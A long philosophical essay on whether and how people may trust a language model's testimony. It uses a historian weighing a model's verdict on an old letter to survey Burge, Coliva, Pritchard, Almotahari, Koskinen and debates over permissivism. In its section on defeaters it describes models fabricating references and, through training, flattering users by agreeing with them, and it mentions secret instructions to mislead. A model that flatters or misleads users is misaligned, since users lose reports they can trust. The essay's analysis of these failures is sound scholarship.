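The historian knows she is consulting a language model, and there were none around when she learned to talk. She may reply that the model does as well as people do, but then she is offering evidence about the model and no longer trusting it by default. A child who learns to talk partly from machines would be in a different position, since machine speech might count among her normal conditions.

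### Computers and the opaque genius

Burge wrote about machines in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), which Duede and Davey discuss in detail in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). His example was the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them all. The checking took more than a month, and nobody could repeat it by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become an empirical discipline, because belief in the theorem depended on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results.

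Burge disagreed, and Duede and Davey explain why by comparing the computer with memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may recall that she has already proved a lemma and carry on without testing her memory, and her published proof contains no premise about it. Burge counted memory among the "resources for rationality", which are "other things equal, to be believed", and he put Appel and Haken's computer in the same class. So they were entitled by default to accept its print-out, unless they learned that the machine was malfunctioning. A thermometer is not a resource for rationality, because trusting one goes beyond reasoning.

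The computer has this status because it carries out Appel and Haken's own reasoning. They understood the program well enough that they could in principle have said, at any point, which case it was checking and how. Burge contrasted the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. Other mathematicians might believe her theorems because she has so often been right, but they would not have the kind of entitlement that Appel and Haken had to rely on the print-out.

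Duede and Davey put language models in the genius's position, because nobody can generally say how a trained network gets from a question to an answer. They imagine a mathematician who trains a network to recognise which graphs (points joined by lines, representing maps) need no more than four colours. The network has never made a mistake in testing, and it passes all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases. The mathematician would have strong inductive grounds for believing the theorem, but not an entitlement of Burge's kind. She could regain one by using a transparent program to check a written proof, though she would then be entitled to accept the checker's result.

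In his earlier paper, Burge held that most people knew Pythagoras's theorem on someone else's word before they knew a proof. This seems to conflict with the case of the genius, because it is not obvious why a pupil may take her teacher's word for a theorem if nobody may take the genius's. The two papers are consistent if the pupil relies on her teacher as a rational speaker, while Appel and Haken rely on the computer as an extension of their own reasoning. The genius is too opaque to extend anyone's reasoning, but she is still a speaker. A language model is just as opaque, so Burge's argument about computers does not justify trusting it. Any default entitlement to believe it would have to come from its being a rational speaker, and whether it is one is in dispute.

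### The charge of gullibility

Elizabeth Fricker objected in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that default trust gives people permission to be gullible. She thought a hearer should watch a speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence and should not believe her merely because no doubt has come to mind. The usual reply is that hearers lose the right to trust by default whenever they have a reason for doubt, called a defeater, and that people notice many defeaters without looking for them. For example, if a stranger keeps glancing at a friend before she answers, her listener no longer has a right to take her word.

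This reply depends on the hearer's ability to notice defeaters. With people, she can often rely on hesitation, tone of voice or an obvious stake in the matter. But a language model can state an invented date in the same even tone as a real one. A user who waits for signs of doubt in the text may therefore be as gullible as Fricker feared, unless she knows something about how such systems fail.

Foley and Zagzebski defend default trust by starting from self-trust. We all trust our own faculties, although we cannot show that they are reliable without using them. Foley and Zagzebski argue that consistency then requires us to trust other people's faculties by default too. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, replies that we may trust our own faculties because we could not have any beliefs otherwise. We are not forced in the same way to trust everyone else. We use our own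 faculties to gather ordinary evidence about which people are reliable on which subjects, and our trust in them usually rests on this evidence. Even if the argument from consistency worked for people, it would not clearly extend to AI, because Zagzebski applies it to "others who share my faculties", which she takes to mean virtually all other human beings.

Fricker holds that a hearer with no strong opinion should accept someone's word if she has empirical grounds to think that person is an expert. To give up a firm opinion, she needs grounds to think the other person is more expert than she is. The historian had no opinion about the bridge, but she had already given the daughter's copy a probability of 70%. Burge's principle also helps her less with the copy, because it lets stronger reasons outweigh the speaker's word, and her own assessment of the letter may be one of them.

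Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues (2012) debate a related objection in *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust*. Paul Faulkner points out that speakers want to have an influence and hearers want to be well informed, and that these interests may differ. He concludes that a hearer needs a particular reason to believe any given piece of testimony. He thinks such reasons are plentiful, such as the belief that the speaker cares about the hearer's needs. It is much harder to say whose interests matter when the testimony comes from an AI system that a company built and sells.

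### Defeaters for AI systems

Some defeaters give a reason to doubt everything a source says, while others affect only certain subjects or kinds of statement. If the hearer can tell which statements are affected, he can keep trusting the rest by default. For example, a shopkeeper who hears of forged fifty-pound notes can still accept fives without checking them, but he has to check every fifty.

Language models sometimes fabricate books, quotations or archive references. A network trained to produce likely text can produce a plausible shelfmark for a document that does not exist. A historian who knows this is no longer entitled to accept the system's references unchecked, because real and invented ones look alike. She may still be entitled to accept its statement that people in 1791 wrote with quills, which many texts repeat. Her entitlement to trust the system therefore narrows if the fabrications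 are confined to kinds of statement she can recognise. If she also found fabrications scattered among plain facts, she would lose that entitlement altogether.

Developers also train models to give answers that people prefer, and people may prefer agreement. The historian therefore has a reason to doubt the system when it praises her draft or endorses an opinion she has already expressed. She has less reason to doubt it when it contradicts her, although disagreement doesn't guarantee honesty, since a user who likes to feel shrewd may be pleased to hear that a story is "too convenient". Training to please thus narrows her entitlement to trust the system without removing it. The effect varies between users, because a statement that flatters one may disappoint another. The historian can partly protect herself by asking about the letter before giving her own opinion of it.

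Commercial interest works in a similar way. A company that sells an AI system gains if users come back often and think well of its products. The historian should not simply accept what the system tells her about that company, its competitors or the system's own accuracy, but that interest is irrelevant to when a bridge opened. If the dealer's auction house had supplied the system, the interest would extend to the letter, and she would not be entitled to accept the system's verdict on it. Burge's argument supports this, since he allows hearers to presume sincerity only when nothing suggests a special interest.

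Unfamiliar cases are harder. A person who has never seen anything like the daughter's copy may well say so, whereas a model may give a confident verdict anyway. The historian loses her entitlement to accept the model's judgement on cases unfamiliar to it, but she can't easily tell which ones they are, because she can't survey the text it learned from. A case that looks unusual to her may be common in that text, or vice versa.

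Evidence of tampering removes the entitlement completely. If the historian learned that someone had secretly instructed the system to mislead her, she would lose her entitlement to trust it, just as Appel and Haken would have lost theirs if they had learned that their computer was malfunctioning.

Without such tampering, any default entitlement she has is strongest for unremarkable facts that many texts repeat and that nobody profits from misstating. The verdict on the letter is not a fact of this kind. She can answer some of these doubts with evidence, for example by checking a sample of the system's references, but her trust then rests on that evidence, as Hume required, rather than on a default entitlement.

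### Hinge trust

To check a reference, the historian has to trust her eyesight, her memory and the archive's catalogue. She could test these too, but only by trusting something else. *Hinge trust* (Coliva 2025) develops this idea from *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein's last notebooks. Some propositions, such as that the earth has existed for a very long time, look like ordinary facts but are held fixed during inquiry. If the historian seriously doubted that one, no watermark could count as evidence about 1791. Wittgenstein compared such propositions to hinges, which must stay in place for the door to turn.

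Coliva argues that we acquire our hinges through a kind of trust that comes before any justified belief. A child cannot establish that her parents are reliable before she learns to talk from them, because establishing anything requires a language and some methods of inquiry. This trust is a stance of unquestioning reliance, which people take towards their senses, memory and artifacts as well as towards one another. Wittgenstein wrote that he trusted physics textbooks although he had only scattered evidence about how people produce them, and Coliva compares this with how people use Google Maps.

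In her view, good will and commitment often accompany trust but are not part of trust itself. She therefore uses the word more broadly than Baier did, applying it to some cases that Baier would call mere reliance.

Coliva applied this account to AI, under the name "e-trust", in her talk at the UC Irvine conference. In her abstract, she argues that accounts of trust between persons have serious difficulty explaining how anyone could trust an AI system, and that they often confuse trust with trustworthiness. Hinge trust avoids the difficulty because it does not require the trusted party to be a person.

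This may explain how people can trust AI, but such trust may still be foolish. Coliva allows that when the stakes are very high, it may be advisable to start with neither trust nor distrust, and to trust people only after establishing that they are trustworthy. The historian can do this with her system because she already has a language and methods of inquiry. A student who had learned to weigh documents from the system would find it much harder, because he would be testing the system by standards he got from it.

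Duncan Pritchard (2023), whom Coliva names as a dissenter, denies that hinge commitments are a kind of trust. A climber can trust a rope while undecided about whether it will hold, and other people can call her trust reasonable or reckless. In normal circumstances, a person is not undecided about whether she has hands, and her certainty is neither reasonable nor unreasonable, because people take such certainties for granted when they weigh reasons. If she wakes in hospital after a serious accident, she may sensibly wonder whether she still has hands and check, but then having hands is no longer a hinge commitment for her.

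Pritchard argued mainly against Crispin Wright, who held that we have a right to trust our most basic presuppositions because we cannot inquire without them and have no specific reason to doubt them. Coliva answers that Pritchard took his idea of trust from Wright, or from moral accounts of trust, and that this idea does not fit what Wittgenstein meant.

Coliva and Pritchard disagree partly about what "trust" means. Whichever of them is right, the historian's confidence in her AI system is not a hinge commitment in Pritchard's sense, because she can use the system while undecided about how good it is, and her colleagues can reasonably criticise her for relying on it too much. She also doesn't meet Wright's condition, since historians worked without language models for centuries. Wright's argument may give her a right to trust her eyes when she reads the system's answer, but not to believe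 the answer.

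## Arguments that an AI system cannot be trusted as a speaker

A historian may come to trust a new colleague over the years as someone who answers for what she says. Several philosophers argue that no current AI system could earn this kind of trust, however often it is right, because it lacks something a speaker needs. They disagree about what is missing, and none denies that people can learn from AI systems in some other way.

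### Respect for the listener

Grice described conversation as cooperation. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, builds on his account to argue that current language models cannot make assertions:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Current language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
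4. To make an assertion, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way takes the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So current language models cannot make assertions.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to what one's partner wants from a conversation, and to act accordingly. Almotahari adapts the idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, for whom respecting something means giving it due weight in deciding what to do. In this sense, a boxer can respect an opponent's left hook without admiring the opponent. "Assertion" is used here only for speech that passes on knowledge directly as part of a shared inquiry. Very young children tell us things without making assertions in this sense.

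Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller asked why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn from it in the same way. Almotahari answers that passengers do not learn from it in the same way, because only the employee is cooperating with them. This answer depends on the claim that language models are incapable of discursive respect.

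Almotahari argues indirectly that language models do not respect the people they talk to. When two people share an undertaking and one respects the other's aims in it, the other ought to do the same, or he is free riding. Suppose a man asks a lost-looking stranger at a station whether she needs help, then wanders off as she begins to answer, explaining that he was just curious. He has wronged her. But if he closes a browser tab while a language model is halfway through its answer, he owes it nothing. Since we would owe respect to a model that respected us, Almotahari concludes that the model does not. He compares people who feel they should be polite to chatbots to players who dislike hurting a dog in a video game, though they know it isn't real.

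The weakest part of Almotahari's argument is the suggestion that we owe models nothing because they cannot suffer the harm that disrespect does to people, such as making them feel small. A speaker that cannot be hurt may still give proper weight to what its listener wants. An angel immune to insult, for example, might take great care over a question. Almotahari also makes an exception for conversations with small children, who owe the adult nothing in return because the adult puts in most of the effort. Someone who knows far less than the model about eighteenth-century bridges may be in the child's position, and then closing the tab would be harmless whatever the model was like.

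Almotahari also argues more directly that models produce falsehoods because they are trained to produce plausible text, whether or not it is true. This describes the first stage of training better than the later ones, in which developers reward good answers. Those rewards may still fail to produce anything like concern for the user's aims, but we would have to study the models to find out.

Almotahari ends the paper by questioning whether models understand language at all, drawing on an idea of Michael Dummett's. Someone who could sort final chess positions into wins and losses, but had no idea that players try to win, would not understand winning. In the same way, someone who did not know how to aim at truth in making assertions would not understand what it is for a sentence to be true. Almotahari argues that models without discursive respect lack this know-how, and asks how they could then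 know what sentences mean. This challenge is not a proof, and it is only as strong as the argument that models lack discursive respect.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, the historian can still learn from her system. Almotahari allows that models may pass on knowledge by reliable signalling, roughly as macaques do. A hearer who finds out that a speaker did not care about her aims can still learn from him, provided she has independent evidence that what he said was reliable.

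### Someone to answer for it

Many writers on the ethics of AI agree that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that in that case nobody can hold it responsible for what it says either. They rely on Brandom's account of assertion, as Fenoglio does, and their argument has five steps:

1. To assert something is to act, and to take on responsibility for defending it with reasons.
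2. Only a moral agent can take on this responsibility.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines cannot assert anything.
5. So a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person answers for it.

On one view, someone who means what she says must be ready to act on it as well as argue for it. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. She shows no sign of grabbing her favourite toy and running, so she cannot mean it.

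Sparrow and Flenady have their own reason for denying that machines are moral agents. They argue that holding someone responsible makes sense only if that person could feel remorse, and that we distinguish remorse from irritation partly by a person's face and tone of voice. We could not do this with something that looked like a filing cabinet. They admit that this is controversial, but their larger argument works equally well with any other reason for denying machines' moral agency.

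Sparrow and Flenady compare AI output to the squawk of Brandom's imagined parrot, which squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as we could from a photocell. But we cannot use the squawk itself as a premise, because the parrot has not claimed anything. Unlike the parrot, a language model can add that red things are coloured and are not green. They reply that the model cannot stop when a light turns red, or answer for failing to stop. A driverless car can stop at a red light, so their reply has to rest on the point about responsibility.

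The last step does not follow, because the parrot's squawk is good evidence that something red is nearby even though the parrot asserts nothing. Sparrow and Flenady say that whoever draws the conclusion is responsible for drawing it. This is true, but it is also true of someone who predicts rain from the clouds, and nobody has to answer for the clouds. A person's willingness to answer for a machine does not make its output more likely to be true, since a salesman may vouch for a bad machine. Sparrow and Flenady therefore want the person to be well qualified and, in most cases, to have some way of checking that the machine works. They accept that it may be enough for someone with a record of sound judgement to have seen the machine work reliably over time. In that case the evidence comes from observing the machine, which the historian could do herself.

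It still matters who answers for a statement, because somebody may have to correct the record or pay for the damage if it is false. People also need to trace claims to their origin. In an example from *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, and anyone judging Alice would want to know whether both were relying on Eve. A model's output may likewise give the historian the date the bridge opened without showing her that every account the model was trained on had copied the same guidebook.

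Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, starts instead from the beliefs that people do get from machines. A driver whose navigation system tells her that road 31 is closed comes to believe that it is closed. Most theories of testimony exclude this case, because they require a testifier to have intentions, to be open to assessment as a responsible agent, and to be a possible object of trust. Freiman agrees that machines meet none of these requirements. He therefore proposes a separate concept, AI-testimony, with four conditions:

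- The AI's output states something, or lets the hearer infer it.
- An AI generated the output, and no other human was directly involved in delivering it.
- The hearer experiences it much as she would experience a person's testimony.
- What it states is true.

Freiman leaves responsibility with the many people who build and run such systems, though he admits that it is hard to divide among them. The new concept names the driver's belief but does not explain what justifies it. The definition, read literally, would even count a lucky guess as a source of knowledge, because it requires the statement to be true but not the system to be reliable. Freiman also reports a more useful concession from Elizabeth Fricker. She calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but accepts that a passenger does not lose her grounds for believing an announcement just by discovering that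 the voice is artificial.

### Belief

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, asks less of a speaker than respect or moral agency. His argument runs as follows:

1. An informant who deserves interpersonal trust must present information that she believes to be true.
2. Nobody can believe information without understanding it.
3. Generative AI does not understand the information it presents.
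4. So generative AI cannot deserve interpersonal trust as an informant.

In support of the first premise, Pritchard points out that a liar who tells the truth by mistake has still betrayed his listener. He also borrows a case from Lackey, in which a creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution well because her job requires it, but doesn't believe it. Pritchard imagines a pupil who gives up the creationism of his upbringing because of her lessons and later learns what she believes. The pupil would feel betrayed, even though everything she taught him was accurate.

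Lackey used the teacher to argue instead that the pupils gain knowledge from her lessons even though she lacks it herself. Iizuka (2024) notes in *Taking It Not at Face Value* that Lackey requires testimony to be reliable, not that the testifier know what she reports. Pritchard agrees that the pupils can and should rely on their teacher. His belief condition may therefore prevent them from trusting her as a person, but they can still learn from her.

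The teacher's lessons follow textbooks written by biologists who did believe in evolution. Similarly, the system's date for the bridge presumably comes from people who believed it. The system's verdict on the letter is more like the teacher's answer when a pupil brings in a strange bone that no textbook covers. She might still be good at working out what a biologist would say about it. To learn from her answer, the pupils would need evidence that she had this skill, and whether she believed the answer would not matter much. Lackey herself would not extend the case to machines, because she holds that we get testimonial beliefs only from persons.

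Pritchard's premise that generative AI does not understand what it presents needs more support than he gives it. He argues that AI has learned from a vast number of examples to mimic human reasoning, which is not the same as reasoning. But children also learn to reason partly by imitation, so learning this way does not show that a system merely mimics reasoning. Pritchard also points to systems that describe one picture correctly but fail on another that looks identical to people. This shows that they process pictures very differently from us, but a different process could still involve understanding. He acknowledges that some researchers disagree with him about this.

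Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are among the philosophers who argue, to the contrary, that chatbots have beliefs and intentions and perform genuine speech acts. They start from what chatbots can be seen to do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and take these descriptions literally. They reason that answering a question normally requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and doing something for a reason requires intentions. They think it is a mistake to start from the fact that a model "just" predicts text.

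Almotahari gives a reason to be careful with such descriptions. We also say that a printer "says" the ink is low, and nobody concludes that printers have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a chatbot, unlike a printer, can often explain its message, apply it to a new case or withdraw it when someone objects. How strongly this supports their view depends on how consistent a chatbot's explanations and corrections are, which is a question for experiments. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right and the historian has a speaker she could consider trusting, she would still need evidence that it deserved her trust, because a chatbot with beliefs may be mistaken or may lie.

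Pritchard argues separately that generative AI is unsafe even for mere reliance, because its answers could too easily be false.

### Accountability in science

Scientists often cannot check one another's results. A large research team may have no member who could vouch for all of its work, and colleagues from different fields may lack the expertise to assess each other's contributions. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a widely held view that science therefore depends on trust, and not merely on reliance. Researchers trust their colleagues not to invent data or steal ideas. Torsten Wilholt adds that they have to trust one another to strike an acceptable balance between different risks of error. On this view, it is appropriate to place such trust only in agents who can take responsibility.

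This view can account for reliance on ordinary instruments. A biologist who does not understand her microscope can trust the people who designed it, because they understand it and can answer for it. Koskinen argues that this is not possible with many AI applications, because they are essentially opaque. Paul Humphreys, who introduced the term, calls a process essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible to know everything relevant about how it works. Koskinen argues that if nobody can fully understand an AI application, nobody can take full responsibility for it, and scientists who rely on it do so blindly. She concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how this reliance fits with the trust that science requires, not that scientists should stop using AI.

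Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, psychedelic-looking patch. When someone prints it and places it in a scene, image classifiers label the scene a toaster, almost regardless of what else is there. Brown and colleagues suspected that the classifiers had learned to pick out the most striking object in a picture, but nobody is entirely sure why the patch works. Developers can guard against this fault now that they know about it, but they cannot list a classifier's other faults by inspecting it.

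Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold that scientists may rely on an opaque process if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. Scientists can show this by testing the process, checking whether its results hold under small changes, looking at its past successes and failures, and consulting experts. Koskinen agrees that this account describes current practice well, but objects that it ignores the difference between trust and reliance and does not address who is responsible.

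Koskinen sets the standard for responsibility too high. Anaesthetists use drugs whose action nobody fully understands, yet they are responsible for choosing the dose, watching the patient and knowing the evidence from earlier cases. Koskinen herself remarks that researchers' own thinking is not fully transparent to them, and we still hold them accountable for their results. Scientists could likewise take responsibility for testing an AI application properly and using it only where the tests apply.

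Her point about the balance of risks is harder to answer. The more readily a system calls a story "too convenient", the fewer forgeries it will let through and the more genuine letters it will reject. Training has set this balance, but probably nobody at the company chose it for letters from 1791. The historian can ask a colleague which mistake he would rather make, and why. She can ask the system too, but she cannot assume that its answer describes the balance behind the verdict. She can still make the final decision herself, and she is then responsible for it.

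Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that things other than agents can be suitable objects of trust. On his account, trusting something means having an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. A novice climber relies on her rope while worrying about it, but an experienced climber trusts it and thinks about the climb. After an earthquake, people still have to rely on the ground, but some describe it as having betrayed them. Nguyen thinks this is because trust makes outside things part of our own thinking and acting, so the ground's failure feels like a failure of one's own memory or hands. He presents this as a second form of trust alongside the interpersonal kind, and someone could have it towards an AI system even if all the critics are right.

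Koskinen replies that even if people can feel this way about an instrument, a scientist may not be justified in doing so. Nguyen also distinguishes what trust is from the reasons someone comes to trust. The historian might reasonably stop questioning the system about well-known dates after checking enough of them. If she did the same with its verdicts on letters, she would no longer be reasoning with it.

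### Modelling the system as a testifier

We may be able to answer many questions about relying on AI without settling whether it is a speaker. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes that we model AI systems as testifiers without claiming that they are testifiers. We ask what we would say about a human source in the same role, and then whether the answer carries over. Bell adapts three conditions for doing this from Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science:

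- The human source and the AI system have similar observable features, such as a record of past answers.
- In the human case, those features cause or ground the property we are asking about, such as being the better source to rely on.
- No known difference between the two would break this connection in the case of the AI system.

A layperson choosing between two experts can look at their past records, whether other experts agree with them, and any signs of bias. These matter because they help show which expert is likely to be right, regardless of either expert's intentions. Bell therefore thinks we can compare two AI systems in the same way. Amber Ross similarly argued that opacity alone does not make it wrong to defer to a machine, since patients are often right to defer to doctors whose reasoning they cannot follow.

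Bell prefers this method to inventing concepts such as Freiman's AI-testimony. Suppose a student has several language models write an essay on the fall of the Soviet Union and hands in her favourite. Her professor realises that a model wrote it, but still learns something from it about Soviet media. Freiman's definition may exclude this case because a human chose the essay, but the professor still faces the same question of whether he should believe what he read.

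Bell accepts that the method is less useful for questions about how a system is built, such as how a certain kind of training affects its answers. These questions can be hard to separate from the others. Two historians who agree may have worked in different archives, but two language models may have learned from much the same text, so their agreement could be weaker evidence. Applying Bell's third condition requires knowing which differences matter. This is fairly easy for the date of a bridge, but philosophers disagree about whether a machine's past record supports the same expectations as a person's when the verdict is on an unfamiliar kind of letter.

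### Reliance in the historian's three uses

If the critics are right, the historian cannot reasonably resent the system's mistakes as she would resent a colleague's carelessness. She may still be able to rely on it, but what she needs in order to do so depends on whether she is accepting a fact, following an argument or letting its judgement change her own.

When the system gives her a fact, she needs good grounds for thinking that it is reliable about facts of that kind. She also does not have to believe everything it tells her. Iizuka gives a simple model in which a source is right with probability *a*, and a reader correctly recognises each statement as true or false with probability *b*. She believes the statements that she takes to be true and ignores the rest. The probability that something she believes is true is then:

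P(true, given that she believes it) = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

If a source is right 60% of the time and a reader judges its claims correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the claims she accepts are true. Most of this accuracy comes from the reader's judgment, since she would reach 90% even with a source that was right only half the time. If she could only guess, 60% of the claims she accepted would be true. Iizuka warns that people may judge AI output poorly because they unconsciously treat it as coming from a person.

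The system's argument about the bridge would be just as good if it came from Brandom's parrot. But when the historian follows the argument, she relies on the system not to have left out something important, such as an earlier bridge on the same site. Pritchard makes a related point about a car salesman who says nothing false but lets a customer keep misunderstanding the condition of the car. The historian can guard against omissions by asking other people and looking for missing facts herself.

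Letting the system's judgement change her own is harder, but we can still say what reliance would require. She gave the daughter's copy a probability of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, and lowered it to 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. By Bayes's rule, her new odds should equal her old odds multiplied by how much more or less likely the verdict is if the story is true than if it is false:

2/3 = 7/3 × 2/7

For the verdict alone to justify this change in her belief, the system must be three and a half times as likely to call a false story like this one "too convenient" as a true one. If she had good evidence for that ratio, she could rely on the verdict without trusting the system as a speaker, because the calculation does not require the system to respect her, answer to her or believe what it says. If the system were equally likely to give this verdict on true and false stories, the verdict should not change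 her mind at all.

A historian's colleague knows that he may have to defend his opinion next week, which gives him a reason to be careful and gives her some evidence that he was. If the critics are right that an AI system is not answerable in this way, she can't expect care from it for the same reason and has to find her evidence elsewhere.

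## Arguments over whether trust needs shared standards

The historian's calculation with Bayes's rule did not depend on how the system reached its verdict, so a system with standards quite unlike hers could have justified the same change in her opinion. If the system's answers are right, it is hard to see why she should care how it weighs evidence. Yet people seem to care how a source weighs evidence, even when the source is another person.

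### The reliable clairvoyant

The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman whose clairvoyance gives him beliefs that are nearly always true, though he has no evidence that he has this power. Many people who hear the story call these beliefs irrational. Stewart Cohen imagined the reverse case, in which an evil demon feeds a man called Dupe false experiences and Dupe reasons from them just as anyone else would. Dupe's beliefs are mostly false, but people tend to call them rational.

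Dogramaci (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, asks why people call beliefs "rational" or "irrational" if what they want from their beliefs is truth. He answers that they do it to keep one another on the same rules for forming beliefs. Suppose a gambler thinks his bad luck is due to turn, gives up the belief when a friend criticises it, and then forms the same belief about his next losing streak. He has not responded to the criticism, because his friend was objecting to the way he forms beliefs. Each person uses such criticism to press others towards her own rules, and over time they settle on shared ones.

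Once people share rules of reasoning, each can serve as what Dogramaci calls an "epistemic surrogate" for the others. If a historian's colleague has read a box of letters that she has not, and he reasons by her rules, he has reached the conclusion she would have reached. She can take his word without seeing the letters, and he can forget most of what was in them.

Surrogates can still mislead when they pass on only their conclusions. In Dogramaci's example, early polls suggest that a party will nominate a woman, and later polls suggest that it will nominate a black candidate. Someone who heard only these conclusions might expect the nominee to be a black woman, although the early polls favoured Hillary Clinton and the later ones Barack Obama.

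Dogramaci does not think that trust requires shared rules. A listener needs only a rational belief that the speaker is likely to be right, and she could have that belief about Norman. The difficulty is that somebody has to learn a good deal about Norman's subject independently to check him. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, add that by the end of the check, that person may well have found the answer herself. Dogramaci also allows that a "radically alien" set of rules could be as reliable and powerful as ours, in which case we promote our own rules only by convention.

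The effort of checking matters less for an AI system than for Norman, because many people consult the same language model and can all rely on one published check. The check still has to cover the kind of question each person asks, and it may no longer apply once the company changes the model.

Dogramaci also suggests that people could tell Norman how reliable his visions are, so that he can treat them as evidence and reason from them by everyone else's rules. The historian did much the same when she put the system's verdict into Bayes's rule. The verdict changed her opinion about the letter, but her own standards determined by how much. She would need a stronger reason to let the system change those standards, for instance by making her more suspicious of burned originals in general.

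### Whose opinion to adopt

A stricter view, which philosophers call uniqueness, holds that people with the same total evidence cannot rationally differ at all. Its opponents are called permissivists. In *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, Greco and Hedden (2016) defend uniqueness by asking what we commit ourselves to when we call someone's belief rational. They propose a principle, Deference, under which the historian should adopt a colleague's belief if she judges it rational and does not think she has relevant evidence that he lacks. They argue that permissivism fits badly with Deference for two reasons.

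Suppose two colleagues have the same evidence for a claim about the daughter's copy, and one gives the claim a probability of 40% and the other 70%. If the historian judges both opinions rational and knows nothing that the colleagues don't, Deference requires her to adopt both figures, which is impossible. A permissivist may reply that the colleagues should converge once they learn that they disagree. But then their evidence includes the disagreement, and the permissivist has conceded that this larger body of evidence supports only one answer.

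Suppose that one colleague cares more than the historian about how simple an explanation is, and less about how much it explains. Even if she finds his weighting reasonable, she would be adopting a weighting she rejects if she took over his figure. The permissivist could avoid this by limiting Deference to people who share one's standards. Greco and Hedden object that the historian would then treat a rational colleague with different standards just as she treats an irrational one, so calling him rational would not guide her.

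She may still call him rational to say that he has made no mistake, or that his objection deserves an answer. But the case of the two weightings shows that his being reasonable does not give her enough reason to follow him when his standards differ from hers. She would also need evidence that he is usually right, and with that evidence she could follow him despite the difference in standards.

### Several reasonable standards

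Permissivists begin from ordinary disagreements. Gideon Rosen pointed to palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, though none of them need be irrational. Defenders of uniqueness can answer with Alvin Goldman's point that two people hardly ever have exactly the same evidence, because each brings a lifetime of other experience. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, replies that this counts too many things as evidence. We trust a palaeontologist over a philosopher about dinosaurs because she has more of the relevant evidence, regardless of who has more experience of unrelated things, such as grocery stores in Ohio.

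Schoenfield also doubts that anything could determine the single right response that uniqueness requires. If it is rational to believe that all ravens are black after seeing enough black ones, uniqueness implies that there is an exact number at which the belief becomes rational. No general principle of reasoning seems to explain why that number should be 28 rather than 27.

Schoenfield defends a form of permissivism on which what people should believe depends on both their evidence and their standards, and more than one set of standards can be reasonable. Roger White objected that a permissivist might as well take a pill that gives her one of the permissible beliefs at random. Schoenfield answers that the permissivist has a reason to refuse the pill, because she regards her own standards as a better guide to truth than the alternatives. She cannot defend her standards without relying on them,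 but the same is true of anyone who accepts uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports only one rational response.

This answer makes it rather too easy for the historian to keep her 70%. If she may regard her own standards as the better guide, she need not change her view when she learns that the system has different but reasonable ones. An example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec suggests when she should. In *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, they hold that people who reach different conclusions from the same evidence may all be rational, and they illustrate this with the Reasoning Room. Ten people in a room have the same evidence but reason differently. On every question, nine get the right answer and one gets it wrong. Nobody can predict who will be wrong, and in the long run each person is right 90% of the time.

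Only one person in the room is wrong, and that person agrees with nobody, so any two people who agree are both right. If two people disagree, one of them is wrong and neither can tell which, so each should drop to about 50% confidence. Two people with the same standards and the same evidence would always agree, so their agreement would leave each of them at 90%. People can therefore learn more from a reliable partner whose standards differ from theirs than from one who merely repeats their own reasoning.

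Daoust argues that the Reasoning Room also raises an important objection to permissivism. In the example, no two people ever make the same mistake, so anyone who asks for a show of hands can be right every time. One difficulty for permissivism is that it would then be odd to stick with an answer that nobody else gave. A permissivist can reply that the show of hands is new evidence. The example's assumption also may not hold for a model that learned from historians' writings, since it may have learned some of their mistakes too.

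In a later paper, *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*, Schoenfield asks the reader to imagine programming a robot to form accurate beliefs. The programmer has to describe how the robot should respond to what it learns, for example by giving heads a probability of one half when it believes a coin is fair. She may not simply tell it to be rational or to believe only truths. Schoenfield suspects that the ways of forming beliefs we would choose do not settle exactly how confident the robot should be that it will rain in Honolulu next New Year's Day. If rationality demands one exact figure, defenders of uniqueness have to explain why meeting that further demand should make anyone's beliefs more accurate.

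### Charity and strange answers

Donald Davidson argued that we cannot understand a speaker whose standards are too different from our own. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he considered someone who has to work out an unknown language from what people say and do. She cannot tell what a man's sentences mean without knowing what he believes, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which tells her to assume that the man is mostly consistent and mostly right by her own standards, and to prefer translations that make him so.

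Davidson later gave the example of a ketch sailing past while your companion admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its second mast further back. If his eyesight is good and he had a clear view, he probably uses the word differently from you and has made no mistake about the boat. Davidson thought interpretation required this kind of charity, because if no translation made a creature's beliefs mostly true and coherent, we would have no reason to think that it had beliefs or was saying anything.

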